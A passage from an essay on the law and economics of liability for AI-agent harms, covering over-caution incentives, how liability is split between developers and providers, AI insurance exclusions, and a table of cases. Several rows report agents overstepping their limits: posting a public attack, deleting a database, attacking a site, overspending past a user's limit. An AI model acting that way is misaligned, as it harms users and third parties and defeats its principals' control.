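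A provider that pays for every mistake might make its agent too cautious. Suppose it could reduce the remaining harm from $4 to $3 by adding a second approval screen that took up $20 worth of each user's time a year. The provider would save $1 while the user would lose $20. Competition should discourage this, because users notice a tedious product more readily than a small risk to strangers. An unclear negligence standard can also lead to too much caution, since Shavell shows that companies may take excessive care to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

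Competition may not protect truthful criticism. An honest review of a builder's poor work is useful to his future customers, but they don't pay the provider for it. If the provider were liable for false reviews and earned nothing from true ones, it might stop its agent from posting any criticism. Holding an accusation for the user's approval would be better than blocking it. If the approval screen identified the accusation and asked whether the user knew it to be true, it would also be fair to hold her responsible for approving a lie.

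Users might become careless if the provider always paid. In the main example this does no damage, because monitoring was not worth $30. But some precautions take users little effort, such as stating a spending limit or reporting a wrong purchase the same day. The law could make the user bear a small fixed amount, like the $50 that American cardholders can lose, or refuse compensation to a user who ignored a specific warning.

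That defence should not apply if the provider made supervision impossible. Some agents create other agents to carry out parts of a task. *Operational Agency* argues that if the developer's design hides what these agents do from the user, the developer cannot escape liability by pointing out that the user failed to step in.

### Dividing liability between the developer and the provider

When a start-up builds its agent on another company's model, each can take different precautions. The start-up can add the confirmation step for $2, and the model developer can do the extra training for $1. Once the step is in place, the training prevents another $1.50 of harm. If the law splits every loss equally, the training saves the developer only 75 cents, so the developer will not do it.

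One solution is to make the start-up pay for everything and let it bargain with the developer. The start-up would gain by paying anything up to $1.50 for the training. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of bargain mathematically, with one developer supplying several competing companies that pay for accidents and negotiate the developer's fees. The developer may invest too little in safety because its fees do not capture everything the companies gain. Competition, however, generally leads the companies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The model covers ordinary errors that more training can reduce, so it fits unwanted purchases better than catastrophes.

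*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and another company that adapts it, with the two sharing the revenue. With no regulation, the developer invests in safety because a safer product earns more. If the law sets a low minimum standard for the adapting company alone, the developer can spend less on safety and leave the other company to make up the difference. The final product may meet the standard but be less safe than it would have been without one. In a numerical example with three adapting companies, this happened to the products of two. Adding a minimum standard for the developer removed the effect.

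Tsoy does not find this effect in his model, where minimum standards for either side raise investment, although strict ones reduce profits and may drive the developer out of the market. He attributes the difference partly to his more detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. Both papers analyse safety standards rather than damages, so they are only indirect evidence about liability. They suggest that relying on the agent provider alone to make the developer invest in safety would be risky.

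According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a 2026 Colorado law divides liability by fault between the developers of automated systems and the companies that deploy them. The law applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that those systems influenced. Shavell's analysis partly supports this approach. Under a negligence rule, if only one company is careless, it faces the whole loss, so it cannot save money by relying on the other company's care. But a court would have to judge how well the developer trained its model.

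A victim should not have to settle that question before getting paid. If the builder could recover his full damages from either liable company, as the EU's product directive allows, he could sue the start-up and leave it to reclaim part of the money from the developer. Making developers pay the damages owed by every bankrupt start-up, even when the model was sound, would give them a reason to check whom they supply. But they might then refuse to supply small customers, as DuPont refused to supply implant makers.

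### Insurance

Insurance lets a small company compensate victims whose losses exceed its assets. It can also preserve the company's reason to take care. If the insurer knows whether an agent has the confirmation step, it could charge $10 per user without the step and $4 with it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. Adding the step would then save the company the same $6 as if it paid the damages itself. If the insurer can't tell whether the agent has the step, it will charge the same premium either way, and adding the step will save the company nothing.

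Users who cannot pay have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover for the $5,000 loss would cost $10 a year without the step. A user who could lose only $1,000 would pay $2 to protect herself and $8 to protect strangers.

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the silent cover for hacking that insurers once provided. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes libel. Another removes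 cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

With either of the first two, a start-up's general liability policy would not cover the false review. Such a policy would not normally cover the ticket buyer's loss anyway, because that loss is purely financial. Companies insure against such claims through professional liability policies, but Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through those as well. These are all business policies, so the homeowner would have to check her own home insurance, which in the United States often covers injuries and property damage but not libel.

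Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August. He found no replacement cover from an admitted insurer, meaning one licensed by the state where it sells. The count does not show how many businesses have lost cover, because insurers can choose whether to add an exclusion to a particular policy.

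Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because all of a provider's users run the same software and one fault can affect them all. If an agent's errors are independent, a provider with a million users and the confirmation step can expect about 800 accidents a year, costing $4 million, with little variation in the total. If an update disabled the step for everyone, the yearly total would rise to about 2,000 accidents and $10 million. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Insurers also have few past losses to help them estimate how often such failures will happen.

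A law that required insurance could therefore shut small providers out of the market if no insurer would cover them. Some new companies are trying to offer that cover. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that monitors agents could see whether a safeguard was working and set its prices accordingly. But $10 million would not cover many failures like the faulty update, and Harbor's customers are companies, not people who run agents at home.

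### Who paid and who could have prevented the harm

The table applies the cheapest-avoider test to the main cases and the two invented examples. The fourth column is a judgement because no court calculated the costs, and in several cases it depends on the claimant's allegations being true. The two parties are most often the same when a company's own product communicated with the public. They tend to differ when an agent worked through somebody's account or when the harm was purely financial.

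| Case | Harm | Who paid or was sued | Who could have prevented it most cheaply | Same party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Public attack on a volunteer programmer | Nobody | The operator, by reading posts before publication | No |
| *Walters* | False embezzlement claim, seen by one reader | OpenAI, which won | The reader, who checked it | No |
| Wolf River | Cancelled solar contracts | Google, undecided | Google, by checking claims about lawsuits against their sources | Yes, if Google pays |
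| Munich ruling | Publishers falsely linked to scams | Google, ordered to stop but not to pay | Google, by correcting the summary after the warning | Yes |
| *Bouck* | Investors' losses from fraudulent adverts | Meta; case dismissed | The scammers; among lawful businesses, Meta | Partly |
| Air Canada | Wrong advice about a fare | Air Canada, which paid | Air Canada, by correcting its chatbot | Yes |
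| Workday | Allegedly discriminatory rejections | Workday, undecided | Workday by testing, and employers by auditing results | Partly |
| *Garcia* | Death of a 14-year-old | Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which settled | Character Technologies, through age checks and safer design | Mostly |
| PocketOS | Deleted database and days of disruption | PocketOS and its customers bore the disruption | Railway, by delaying deletions | No |
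| Hugging Face | Attack by test agents | OpenAI, undecided | OpenAI, by securing its tests | Yes |
| Ticket example | $1,500 of overspending | Probably the user | The agent provider, by enforcing the limit | No |
| Review example | Two cancelled orders | The homeowner or provider, if the builder proves fault; otherwise the builder | The agent provider, by holding accusations for approval | Only if the provider pays |
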